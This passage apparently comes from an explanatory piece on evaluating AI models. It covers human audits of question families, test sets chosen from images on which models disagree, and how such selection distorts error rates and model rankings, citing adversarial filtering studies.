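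The audit found faults in 46% of the families, even though at least three out of four people had already answered the original question correctly. This figure covers all types of fault, so the share due to ambiguity is unclear. Still, it suggests that a quick check of whether people can answer a question isn't enough to rule out flaws.

This method can find errors that all the models share, which a search for disagreement can't. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues later evaluated failed the same variant. The disadvantage is the work involved, since every question needs a reference answer before anyone can know that a model has failed. The human check took 1,260 answers for the original questions alone.

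People and models also found different things hard. Models were least accurate on questions about vision, where people did best. Models correctly answered 89% of the final questions that all four people had solved and 93% of those that three had solved, so small differences in human agreement didn't help predict which questions models would fail.

### What a test set of disputed images cannot measure

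Test sets chosen by disagreement, including those in the MAD competition, do not measure a model's overall error rate. Suppose models disagree on 1,250 of 10,000 images, and one model is wrong on 40% of those and on 2% of the other 8,750. It makes 500 + 175 = 675 errors, so its overall error rate is 6.75%, much lower than the 40% measured on the disputed images.

The 2% can come only from people checking images on which the models agree, where any error is shared. A tester can label a random sample of the agreed images and another of the disputed ones, then weight the two error rates by the size of each group. This gives an overall error rate while still allowing close study of the disputed images. *Humanity's First Exam* has the same limitation as a disputed test set, and Kelly and colleagues state that its questions are not a uniform sample of everyday ones.

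Selecting images by disagreement can also bias comparisons between models. Suppose three classifiers answer yes-or-no questions, each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A tester keeps only the images on which the first two disagree. Exactly one of those two is right on each image, so each scores about 50%. The third classifier, which wasn't used in the selection, still scores 90% and looks far better than the others, although all three are equally good.

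The effect is usually smaller in real models because their errors overlap. It probably still helps explain why the 17 classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not targeted matched people more often than the four they had targeted.

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this problem in language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They filtered four test sets by removing questions that simple classifiers could answer from one model's features, and repeated this with 18 different models. On one test of logical inference, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models.

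In Phang and colleagues' study, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same base as the filter were disadvantaged most. The filtered sets also contained too many questions on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on the questions with the least certain answers. The study selected questions for difficulty, not for disagreement between models, but a search for disputed images can easily collect doubtful labels in the same way.

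High disagreement doesn't guarantee a good ranking of models. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) compared several ways to choose difficult texts for testing language models. Texts chosen for difficulty beat a random selection on all four criteria, including how well they separated good models from bad ones. Texts on which the models' scores varied most did not consistently do well.

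A tester can reduce the unfairness by using one group of models to choose the images and ranking a different group. Kelly and colleagues came close to this because 16 of their 18 models appeared after they had finished collecting questions. The separation isn't complete, since some of the new models are successors to those that helped choose the questions and may share their weaknesses.
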